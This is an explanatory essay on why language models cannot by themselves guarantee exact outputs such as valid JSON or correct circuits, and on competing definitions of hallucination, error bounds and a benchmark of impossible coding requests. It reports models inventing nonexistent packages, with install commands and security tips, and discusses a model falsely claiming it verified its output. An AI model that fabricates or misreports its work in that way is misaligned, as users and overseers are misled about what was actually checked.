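# Why language models cannot by themselves guarantee exact constraint satisfaction, and what hallucination means when outputs must be exactly right

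## Hard constraints and how a language model produces text

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. It writes a whole document by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The same procedure produces letters, summaries, data files, staff rosters, computer programs and descriptions of electronic circuits. A letter with an awkward phrase is still usable, but a data file with one missing bracket may be useless to the program that reads it, and a circuit with one wrong connection computes wrong answers. People often call such errors hallucinations, a word with several competing definitions. How far engineers can rely on a language model for exact work depends on what "exactly right" means for the task and on how the model produces its text.

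### Constraints and preferences

A hard constraint is a condition that an output either meets or fails. A preference, usually called a soft constraint in the technical literature, can be met to a degree, and a gain in one place can make up for a shortfall in another. For computer programs, *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) treats compiling and passing the required tests as hard constraints, and the share of tests passed as a graded signal. The same set of tests can therefore supply both a hard constraint (pass all of them) and a score (pass as many as possible).

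University timetabling has both hard constraints and preferences. *Feature-based tuning of simulated annealing applied to the curriculum-based course timetabling problem* (Bellio, Di Gaspero and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard problem, in which two lectures can never occupy one room at the same time, and lectures by the same teacher must fall in different periods. A timetable that double-books a room or a teacher is not a solution, however good the rest of it is. Keeping all lectures of a course in one room is a preference, so a timetable that moves a course between rooms only scores worse. Room size is also treated as a preference, with a penalty equal to the number of students in excess of the seats. A university with a strict fire code would presumably make it a hard constraint, since whoever states the task decides which rules are hard.

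JSON, a plain-text format for data records, uses braces, quotation marks and named fields. A schema is a document that lists the fields a record must have and the kind of value each may hold. Suppose a restaurant's booking system requires each record to have a name, a date and the number of guests as a whole number. A record that gives the number of guests as the word "four" fails, even though a person would understand it. Under the validation rules of JSON Schema (2022), a common language for writing schemas, a record is valid only if every part of it satisfies every constraint in the schema. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that a single missing brace can make the next program in the chain fail.

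Logic circuits leave even less room. A circuit takes in signals that are each 0 or 1, passes them through simple components called gates (an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1), and puts out further 0s and 1s. Engineers can write the behaviour they want as a truth table, with one row for every combination of inputs. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Circuit Transformer*, a paper on a model that generates circuits with a guarantee of correctness, use a function with four inputs, x₃ to x₀, and two outputs, y₁ and y₀. Its truth table has 2⁴ = 16 rows. Each cell of the grid below stands for one of those rows and holds the two outputs, y₁ first; the input 1101, for example, is in the line for 11 and the column for 01:

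| | x₁x₀ = 00 | x₁x₀ = 01 | x₁x₀ = 10 | x₁x₀ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃x₂ = 00 | 01 | 00 | 00 | 11 |
| x₃x₂ = 01 | 01 | 00 | 00 | 11 |
| x₃x₂ = 10 | 01 | 00 | 00 | 11 |
| x₃x₂ = 11 | 00 | 11 | 00 | 11 |

The table follows a rule that uses an intermediate value c, which is 1 when x₁ is 1 or when x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The output y₁ is 1 exactly when x₀ and c are both 1, and y₀ is 1 exactly when x₀ and c are equal. Li and colleagues draw two circuits that reproduce all 16 rows, and a third that outputs y₀ = 0 instead of 1 on the input 1101. The third circuit does not implement the function, even though 31 of its 32 output bits, about 97 percent, are correct.

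A more natural mistake would be to overlook x₂ and x₃ and use x₁ in place of c. The resulting circuit would look sensible and match the table on 14 of the 16 rows, failing only where x₂ and x₃ are both 1 and x₁ is 0. Someone who tested five different rows at random would miss the fault 46 percent of the time.

A circuit g implements a function f of N inputs when g(x) = f(x) for every one of the 2ᴺ inputs x. Two circuits or programs are equivalent when they give the same output for every possible input. The number of rows in the truth table doubles with each added input, so a function of 20 inputs has 1,048,576 rows, and a single wrong row still disqualifies the circuit. Size is a preference in this example. Both valid circuits are correct, and the one with five gates, the fewest possible, is better only because it is smaller.

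An output's specification is the full statement of the constraints it must meet, such as the schema, the timetabling rules or the truth table. A valid output meets every hard constraint in the specification, and a checker is a program that decides whether a finished output is valid. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for an internet standard, describes a schema as defining a set of documents. The checker, which the draft calls a validator, accepts documents in the set and rejects all others, and its result must depend only on the schema and the document. Such a checker can confirm that the number of guests is a whole number, but not that four people are coming to dinner.

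Some papers use the terms differently, calling a requirement *hard* if a program can check it and *soft* if a person has to judge it. In *IFDECORATOR* (2025), for example, "exactly 100 words" is hard and a request for a certain emotional tone is soft. The two usages often agree, but they differ for a preference such as keeping a course in one room, which a program can easily check.

### From tokens to a finished output

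Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

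P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work this out for the words "so long and thanks for", with a vocabulary of only four candidates. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the probabilities come out at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the exponential of any number is positive, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A token that would ruin a JSON record may have a tiny probability, but it has one.

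The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and all the tokens before it. Leaving the prompt out of the notation:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the textbook example, "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability can fall considerably as more tokens are multiplied in. If each of 200 tokens had a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding a fatal error, given that none had occurred so far, the whole output would avoid one with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. This example only illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any particular model, because the risk in real outputs varies by token. A closing quotation mark may be nearly certain while a single digit elsewhere has only a 50 percent chance of being right.

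A language model assigns probabilities one token at a time, but a hard constraint is often a property of the finished text. For example, whether a timetable puts two lectures in the same room at the same time can depend on entries hundreds of tokens apart. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) connects this mismatch with a familiar error, in which a model asked for a line with an exact number of syllables writes one with one syllable too many or too few.

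A language model needs a rule for selecting a token from the probabilities at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, so in the example it selects "all" about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8 times. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the usual method, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. It divides every score by a number τ before the softmax. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At 0.1, the probabilities of the two weakest candidates round to zero but are still above it. Some sampling methods discard the least probable tokens before the draw, which makes their probabilities exactly zero. But these methods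 choose what to discard by probability, not validity, so they keep an invalid token if it is probable enough.

Greedy decoding removes randomness but can still produce errors. If the most probable token at some step is wrong, the same prompt leads to the same wrong output every time. Greedy decoding also does not reliably find the most probable complete output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, A has two possible continuations with probability 0.5 each, and B has one with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an output with probability 0.30, while the best output starting with B has probability 0.36. The most probable output may also violate the constraints.

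Greedy decoding is less repeatable in practice than its definition suggests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying outputs at temperature zero, the setting meant to produce greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* links this kind of variation to the number of requests the hardware processes together and to the number and type of processors. Small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to quite different answers.

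### A low violation rate and a guarantee

The violation rate is the probability that a generated output breaks at least one hard constraint. The product formula gives it an exact meaning for a given prompt and plain sampling:

violation rate = 1 − Σ P(x), with the sum over all valid outputs x

The violation rate for a range of prompts is the average of the rates for each prompt, weighted by how often the prompt occurs, so it depends on the model, the method of selecting tokens and the mix of tasks. An output that breaks one constraint counts the same as an output that breaks twenty. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), a set of scheduling problems for testing language models, instead uses "violation rate" to mean the number of broken hard constraints per assignment in a schedule, which can exceed 1. Its feasibility rate is the share of problems for which a model produces a valid schedule,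 so the violation rate as defined here is 1 minus the feasibility rate.

When invalid outputs are possible, plain sampling always has a violation rate above zero, because softmax gives each of them some probability. A rate of one in 10³⁰ would be negligible in practice, because the risk depends on both the size of the rate and the number of outputs.

If each output has a 0.1 percent chance of violating a constraint, the expected number of failures in a million outputs is 1,000. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) applies this kind of reasoning from reliability engineering to unsafe answers, treating each response as a trial with some probability of failure. Broadwater also cautions that responses may not be independent. Dependence doesn't change the expected total, but it can change how widely the actual total varies.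 Independent failures would almost always total between 900 and 1,100, whereas linked failures could be absent for weeks and then occur by the hundred when some awkward kind of request becomes popular.

A failure rate of 0.1 percent is also hard to distinguish from zero by testing. At that rate, a trial of 500 independent outputs would show no failures about 61 percent of the time. An engineer needs about 3,000 outputs in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, and even then the next million outputs could plausibly include several hundred failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) notes that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

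A low violation rate is a statistic about many outputs, whereas a guarantee covers every output, including untested ones, and must be supported by an argument about how the system works. A program can guarantee valid output by running a correct checker on each output and releasing only those that pass. The model inside still fails as often as before, so the user may sometimes receive no answer. A bug in the checker voids the guarantee. If the specification omits a rule, the guarantee still holds but covers less than people suppose. A model with a very low violation rate and no guarantee may therefore serve its users better than a guaranteed system with a careless specification.

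Some of the evidence on exact outputs concerns whether they can be guaranteed. It consists of theorems about what models can and cannot do, and arguments about methods that block invalid tokens during generation or check the output afterwards. Other evidence shows how often outputs meet their constraints, and comes from controlled tests of unaided models, experiments that add penalties to training, and experience with systems in everyday use.

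## What counts as a hallucination when the output can be checked

A checker for the four-input circuit can accept or reject an output by comparing 16 truth-table rows, without a definition of hallucination. But researchers who publish "hallucination rates" for code and circuits define the term very differently, so the same model can have a rate near zero under one definition and a very high rate under another.

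### Unfaithful text and plausible falsehoods

The word "hallucination" first described machine translations unrelated to the original sentence, according to the history in Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Researchers working on automatic summaries then extended it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a company misses its forecast in the article but beats it in the summary. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor rules out.

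Chat models often have no source document, so the meaning of "hallucination" widened again. The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations that conflict with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text, and with established facts. It treats the instruction as part of the input, along with any material supplied with it, so an answer that departs from the instruction counts as a hallucination. It lists incomplete answers as a problem separate from hallucination, such as directions for changing a tire that stop after two of the four steps.

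Whether an output counts as a hallucination can depend on the source of truth it is checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarization might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who studies general question answering might call it correct.

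In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treat them as one kind of error among several. They divide plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and their theorem about unavoidable mistakes covers errors in general. They count a misspelled greeting as an error and "I don't know" as a valid answer. In one easily checked example, a model asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. They call this hallucination intrinsic because it contradicts the prompt. Extrinsic hallucinations, in their definition, contradict the training data or the outside world. This is a stricter test than the one used for summaries, where an extrinsic addition could be true.

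### False claims about a reference world

Liu and colleagues, who released their definition in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026, try to fit all these uses into one scheme. It has three parts that the designer of a test must state:

- The reference world fixes what is true for the task. It can be a document, a database, a web page or the rules of chess together with a position.
- The view is the part of that world that the model can see.
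- The conflict policy settles which source prevails when two disagree.

Together these give a truth function T, which labels each claim true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of claims that a user can find in the output y, given the input x, then

y contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

A claim labeled "unknown" is not a hallucination. An action can also imply a claim. In one example, an agent is asked to click the "Submit" button on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent issues a command to click an element called "submit-btn". Liu and colleagues infer from this command the false claim that such a button exists.

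Liu and colleagues do not count several other failures as hallucinations. An agent that correctly represents which buttons exist but picks a bad one has made a planning error. A model that represents its own uncertainty but sounds confident because training rewarded confidence has made an incentive or reward error. This last exclusion fits badly with the formula, which applies only to the output. A confident wrong date looks the same whether the model's internal picture was wrong or its training rewarded confidence. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture can hallucinate by making overconfident statements. For outputs that a program can check, the formula is the usable part of the definition.

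*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, applies this definition in a benchmark where a program holds the complete state of a grid, a chess game or a computer session and works out the correct answers from it. In the grid tests, GPT-5.5 was wrong 0.4 percent of the time about things in plain view and 25.3 percent of the time when it had to work out cause and effect, such as the result of an action. Its overall error rate was 5.0 percent, which shows that a single rate can hide large differences between kinds of failure even when hallucination is precisely defined.

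### Any failure, or only inventions

Research on code defines hallucination in different ways. In *CodeHalu*, Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024) apply the word to code that is syntactically correct or even plausible but does not run as expected or fails its requirements. They reserve "code error" for faults that stop a program from running, and treat these errors as a subset of hallucinations. *CodeTD* (2026), a paper on detecting bad code before anyone runs it, counts any code that does not solve the problem as a hallucination, on the grounds that the outcome is what matters in practice, whatever its cause. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, a survey by Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), also includes "code smells", such as leftover code that never runs, so under its definition a program can meet every hard constraint and still contain a hallucination.

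In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Mohandas (2026) gives the broad use of "hallucination" a mathematical form that is not limited to code. Each constraint is a yes-or-no test, and an indicator H(x, y) equals 1 if the output y breaks at least one of them. Mohandas describes H = 1 as "a hallucination or other constraint violation", which could mean that some violations are not hallucinations. But he then calls the probability that H = 1 the hallucination probability, which for a fixed prompt equals the violation rate.

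Circuit designers also use a broad definition of hallucination. *HaVen* (2025), a paper on the hardware description language Verilog, classifies misreading a truth table as a "symbolic hallucination".

Other researchers use "hallucination" only when a model invents something. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed". They compare a syntax error to a grammatical mistake, which breaks a rule of the language without misrepresenting the world.

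Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, similarly distinguish code errors from code hallucinations. A code error is a defect in a program that relies only on things that exist and attempts a solvable task. A code hallucination introduces a thing, a property or a claim that does not exist or cannot hold. Under their test, a defect is an error if a perfect debugger could repair the code while keeping the same libraries, methods and claims. A wrong boundary in a sorting program is an error, because the method is real and only the boundary needs to change. Importing the nonexistent module torchtext.secure_tokenizers is a hallucination, because no debugging will make the module exist.

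Researchers relate hallucinations to errors in three incompatible ways. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a subset of errors, Tian and colleagues treat errors as a subset of hallucinations, and Dasu and colleagues treat the two as separate. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* but did not settle the matter. Their definition contrasts hallucination with "a generation error", yet their table of hallucinations includes writing one real sorting method when the user asked for another. They list the difference between a hallucination and a mistake among the field's open problems.

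### Five outputs under eight definitions

Suppose a model delivers each of these outputs without comment:

- a restaurant booking in JSON with its closing brace missing
- the circuit that is wrong only on the input 1101
- a function that should add up a whole list but stops one item early
- a JavaScript program that imports dotenv-vault-lite, a package that the user asked for by name and that does not exist
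- a program for counting exactly how many different values appear in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are

The last request is impossible because an exact count requires a record of which values have already appeared, and that record grows with the number of distinct values.

In the table, "if implied" means that the output counts as a hallucination only if an output can make a claim without stating it. The verdicts are based on each definition's wording, applied to cases that its source mostly does not discuss. The verdicts for JSON also apply definitions written for code to data.

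| Definition | Malformed JSON | Circuit wrong in one row | Off-by-one bug | Nonexistent package | Code for an impossible request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the user's input (Zhang and colleagues) | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | No | If implied | If implied | If implied | If implied |
| False claim about a reference world (Liu and colleagues) | If implied | If implied | If implied | Yes | If implied |
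| Plausible code that fails (Tian and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any incorrect code (*CodeTD*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any broken constraint (Mohandas) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of imagined features (Miranda-Pena and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ungrounded code (Dasu and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The most obvious invention, the program's import of dotenv-vault-lite, conflicts with the facts but not with the prompt, because the user asked for that package. Zhang and colleagues would still count it as a hallucination, under factual conflicts. It is unclear where the missing brace fits in their scheme, because it could be a departure from the instruction or a case of incompleteness. For Kalai and colleagues, the missing brace resembles a spelling mistake. Tian and colleagues exclude it because they require a hallucination to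 have correct syntax, although one of their own examples, a program that repeats itself until it runs out of space, ends in a syntax error.

### Can a wrong circuit be a false claim?

A list of gates is not a statement, so it can be the wrong circuit without being false. But supplying it in response to a request can be seen as making a claim about it. A hotel clerk who is asked for the key to room 12 and silently hands one over has told the guest that it opens room 12. On this view, returning a circuit in answer to a truth table amounts to claiming that the circuit implements the function.

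The framework of Liu and colleagues applies to such a claim with unusual precision. The truth table is the reference world, the model is given all of it, and the checker computes the truth function. Their definition also allows a formal grammar or an executable program to serve as the reference world, and it lets the test designer decide how to extract claims. If the designer extracts only the claim "this output meets the specification", the hallucination rate equals the violation rate.

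But the same reasoning would make every mistake a false claim. A misspelled greeting would falsely imply that it was spelled correctly, and an agent's click on the wrong button would falsely imply that the button was the right one. Kalai and colleagues could then no longer separate hallucinations from other errors, and Liu and colleagues could no longer separate them from bad planning. An implied claim is also easy to cancel. If the model adds "I have not tested this", its answer no longer implies compliance, but the circuit still gives the wrong output on 1101. The number of false claims would fall without the circuit being fixed.

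An import line is different because it works only if the package exists. If the package doesn't exist, the code itself contains a false assumption, however the model presents it. A misplaced gate contains no such assumption, since every component is real.

For exact work, it seems better to record separately whether the output is valid, which the checker decides, and whether the accompanying statements, such as "I verified all 16 rows", are true. A model can produce a valid circuit and falsely report testing it, or produce an invalid circuit with an honest warning.

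### Requests that no program can satisfy

Dasu and colleagues distinguish bugs from inventions, but on a solvable task both show up as a failed test. They therefore built their benchmark around impossible requests, for which no correct program exists, so any attempt at a solution is ungrounded.

Each of the 270 unsatisfiable requests, handwritten across six programming languages, comes with a note on why nobody could satisfy it. Some ask for things that a theorem rules out or that contradict each other, like the fixed-memory counter. Others name packages, functions or settings that do not exist. A smaller group contains misspelled names, libraries from the wrong language and altered versions of textbook problems, where a good answer corrects the mistake or accounts for the change instead of refusing. To detect models that refuse everything, there are also 91 solvable controls, each differing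 from an impossible request by a small edit, such as a real package in place of the invented one.

Seventeen open-weight models (which anyone can download), with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered all 361 requests once. On the impossible requests, 54 percent of responses were hallucinations, 31 percent were refusals, and 15 percent were grounded answers, such as code using the correctly spelled package. A response that pointed out the problem but still supplied the code counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate on these requests ranged from 23 percent for MiniMax-M3 to 90 percent for CodeLlama 7B. On the 1,547 control requests, the models wrongly refused only once and hallucinated about 5 percent of the time.

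Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks, but improved less on invented names. The table gives the share of responses that were hallucinations:

| Parameters | Models | Theoretically impossible tasks | Nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent JavaScript (npm) and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
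| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, went along with all 22 requests in the last column. For dotenv-vault-lite it supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. The small and large models differ in more than size. The small ones date from 2023 and 2024 and the large ones from 2025 and 2026, and Dasu and colleagues ran every model up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form. Two versions of gpt-oss allow a cleaner comparison, because they have the same training recipe but about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both hallucinated on 46 percent of the impossible requests. The larger was slightly better on theory (26 percent against 30) and no better on invented names (80 against 79).

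One plausible explanation is that textbooks discuss famous impossibility results, whereas a model cannot tell from a correctly spelled name that nobody has published the package. Consistent with this, the models fell for invented npm packages 94 percent of the time and for misspelled names of real packages 14 percent of the time. Hallucination rates also differed with wording. They were 64 percent for requests for an example for internal documentation and 43 percent for requests from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide.

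Longer reasoning helped in some cases but left others without an answer. MiniMax-M3, the best model overall, reached its 16,384-token limit without answering on 28 of the 361 requests, 8 of which were solvable. With eight times the limit, it finished 23 of the 28.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged nearly all the responses with access to the note on impossibility. It agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample of 138. That figure may slightly overstate its accuracy, because one of the researchers labeled the sample and then re-examined every disagreement before finalizing the labels. The larger limitation is that Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, and they caution that their results may not carry over to the strongest of these. The 54 percent rate also covers only requests designed to have no solution, so it is weak evidence of how often models invent things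 in ordinary work.

### What the choice of definition changes

The definition of hallucination directly affects how many are counted. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced faulty logic on about 2,095 of 2,443 samples prone to that error, and imported missing or unavailable modules on 3 of 530 samples prone to that one. Someone who counts every failed requirement would report 86 percent for the first group, while someone who counts only invented modules would report 0.6 percent for the second. Neither rate applies to everyday programming, because Tian and colleagues chose samples on which many models had already failed. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found invented library features in 8.1 to 40 percent of responses to three more general sets of Python tasks, depending on the model and the tasks. A claim that a method "halves hallucinations" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies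 which failures were counted.

The definition also suggests a remedy. If the problem is an invented package, a program can look the name up in the registry. If the problem is a faulty circuit whose gates are all real, only a comparison with the truth table will find the wrong row. A lookup also misses some inventions. Dasu and colleagues found that 47 percent of hallucinations installed, imported or called something nonexistent, but another 43 percent used only real code and made false claims in a comment, a name or the explanation. Sometimes the model gave the fictional name to ordinary working code.

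Static analysis, which examines code without running it, has similar limits. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that such tools detected between 14 and 85 percent of library hallucinations. After inspecting the failures by hand, they estimated that even an ideal static tool could catch only 48.5 to 77 percent, depending on the model and tasks. The broad definitions help here because they direct attention to the whole specification, but they don't help an engineer decide where to look.

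Whether the model should refuse depends on the request. The function in the circuit example needs at least five gates. If an engineer asked for a version with four, no valid output would exist, and any four-gate circuit the model gave would be a hallucination by the standard of Dasu and colleagues. If the request set no limit on gates, the same circuit would be an ordinary error, because a perfect debugger could add what was missing. A checker would reject the circuit in both cases, but that rejection would not show that every other four-gate circuit would fail too.

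The violation rate for an unsatisfiable specification is 1, because no output is valid. A refusal also counts as a violation unless the specification allows one. Tests of exact outputs therefore need to record refusals separately from other violations. Otherwise, a model that correctly reports a contradiction scores the same as one that ignores it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks have this fault. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.9. The scheme suits hard constraints because a near miss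 still gets no credit, but admitting failure scores higher than delivering an invalid file.

A model's inability to satisfy a specification does not mean that no solution exists. Mohandas treats abstention as correct on "infeasible" inputs, meaning those where the model breaks constraints more often than the user's risk limit allows. A solvable task can therefore be infeasible for a weak model. Declining it is sensible, but doesn't show whether the specification has a solution.

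The stronger report can sometimes come with evidence. In *WybeCoder*, a system in which language models write programs together with machine-checked proofs, the models could respond to a faulty task by proving that its specification was unsatisfiable. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that all the models but one did so for 12 specifications in an existing benchmark, and the remaining model for 11. A checker can verify such a refusal as strictly as it verifies a program, but only if someone has written the specification in a formal language. For a missing package, the evidence is a search of the registry, and it holds only until somebody publishes a package under that name. For some requests, no proof is available either way. Dasu and colleagues include the existence of a fast general method for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, among claims that are false now but could become true. A model that declines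 to write such a method can accurately say that nobody knows one, but not that none exists.

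## What has been proved about unavoidable errors and exact generation

Many writers have argued that hallucination is inevitable in language models. Theorems do limit what these models can do, but their assumptions differ considerably. Some apply only to a model that faithfully imitates its training data, and need not hold for one that declines to answer. Others concern the difficulty of the task itself and apply equally to people and conventional programs.

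### The small probability of every string

Because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, every finite string of tokens has a positive probability. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than 30, each token has a probability of at least e⁻³⁰/100,000, or about 10⁻¹⁸. Any particular string of 20 tokens then has a probability of at least 10⁻³⁶¹.

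Such a limit holds whether the violation rate is 90 percent or 10⁻³⁰⁰. On real hardware, a token's computed probability can be exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the token's score is more than about 104 below the best one, because its exponential is too small for the number format.

Greedy decoding and methods that discard improbable tokens remove improbable strings, but not errors to which the model assigns high probability. Discarding tokens can even make a valid output impossible. If the only valid token at some step has probability 0.05 and the cutoff is 0.1, the chance of choosing it falls from 5 percent to zero.

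Kalai and colleagues describe a case in which no rule for selecting tokens can lower the error rate. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose half the prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and half are "He lost it and was completely out of", and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model bases its prediction on "out of" both times, so it gives "her mind" the same probability q for both prompts. It is wrong with probability 1 − q on one prompt and q on the other, which averages to one half whatever q is. Modern models use the whole prompt, but the same arithmetic applies whenever a model fails to distinguish two requests that need different answers.

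### Errors from fitting the training data

Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general lower limit on errors. It holds for any model that assigns probabilities to whole outputs, so these errors don't come from writing one token at a time. They relate generating valid outputs to the simpler task of telling valid outputs from errors.

Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. Half the items in a test come from the same source as the training data, which they assume produces only valid outputs. The other half are errors drawn at random, each equally likely. The model's own probabilities supply the verdicts: an item counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejected otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of wrong verdicts, and the bound is

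error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to accepted outputs and the total probability the training source assigns to them.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong verdict separately. Each wrongly accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Wrongly accepted errors therefore add at least twice their share of the test to the model's error rate.

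Now let r be the share of the test made up of wrongly rejected valid outputs. Half the test comes from the training source, so that source produces rejected outputs with probability 2r, and the model produces them with probability at least 2r − δ. At most |V| of these outputs are valid, and the model produces each with probability at most 1/|E|, so valid outputs account for at most |V|/|E| of the total. The rest, at least 2r − |V|/|E| − δ, is the probability of errors. Adding the two contributions gives the bound.

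For a model that answers prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose a company's order records must include each supplier's four-digit code, and the codes follow no pattern. The training data contain the codes for suppliers that account for 80 percent of requests, and the model has learned those perfectly. Each request has two valid answers, the right code and "I don't know", and 9,999 wrong ones. "I don't know" never appears in the training data. The bound then depends on what the model does with the other 20 percent of requests:

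| Response to an unknown supplier | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability spread evenly over all 10,000 codes | 10% | 0 | 19.98% | 20.0% |
| One confident guess | 10% | 20% | None | 20.0% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | 20% | None | 0 |

The bound is almost exact for a model that spreads probability evenly over the possible answers. It gives no information about a model that guesses confidently or one that says "I don't know", because δ cancels the misclassification term in both cases. The abstaining model is never wrong, but the guessing model is wrong as often as the one that spreads its probability evenly. Greedy decoding turns an even spread into a confident guess, so it makes the bound uninformative without lowering the error rate.

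Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The usual training loss is the average of −log P(x) over the training text. Suppose the probabilities of all accepted outputs are multiplied by a factor s, and then all probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. At s = 1, the loss changes with s at a rate whose size is δ. If δ is not zero, some other value of s would therefore lower the loss, and training should find that improvement if the model is flexible enough. Later training with rewards does not tend to keep δ small. OpenAI's GPT-4 histograms show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The bound is therefore mainly about base models, which have had only pretraining.

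For arbitrary facts like the supplier codes, the training data themselves indicate how many errors to expect. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once. It estimates how often a new question will be one that the data never answered, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If N is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 99 percent

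error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A singleton rate of 20 percent suggests that a calibrated base model errs on about 20 percent of such questions, but the lower bound subtracts a correction for sample size that can be large. With 10,000 examples the correction is 90 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. With a million it is 12 points, and with a hundred million it is 1.5 points, leaving a lower bound of about 18.5 percent. Unlike the rules for brackets, package names and serial numbers resemble arbitrary facts of this kind.

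The bound becomes weak where validity is easy to learn. Kalai and colleagues use spelling as their example. A model can separate correct from incorrect spellings almost perfectly, so the misclassification rate is near zero and the right-hand side of the bound is zero or negative. Bracket matching in short JSON records is probably similar. The theorem then gives no reason to expect spelling mistakes, but it doesn't prove that a model makes none.

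Having a good checker for a task does not weaken the bound, though. A short program can decide whether a four-input circuit matches its truth table, but the misclassification rate in the bound is calculated from the model's probabilities. If the model gives valid and faulty circuits similar probabilities, it will produce faulty ones. A better model may fix this. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and counts letters reliably.

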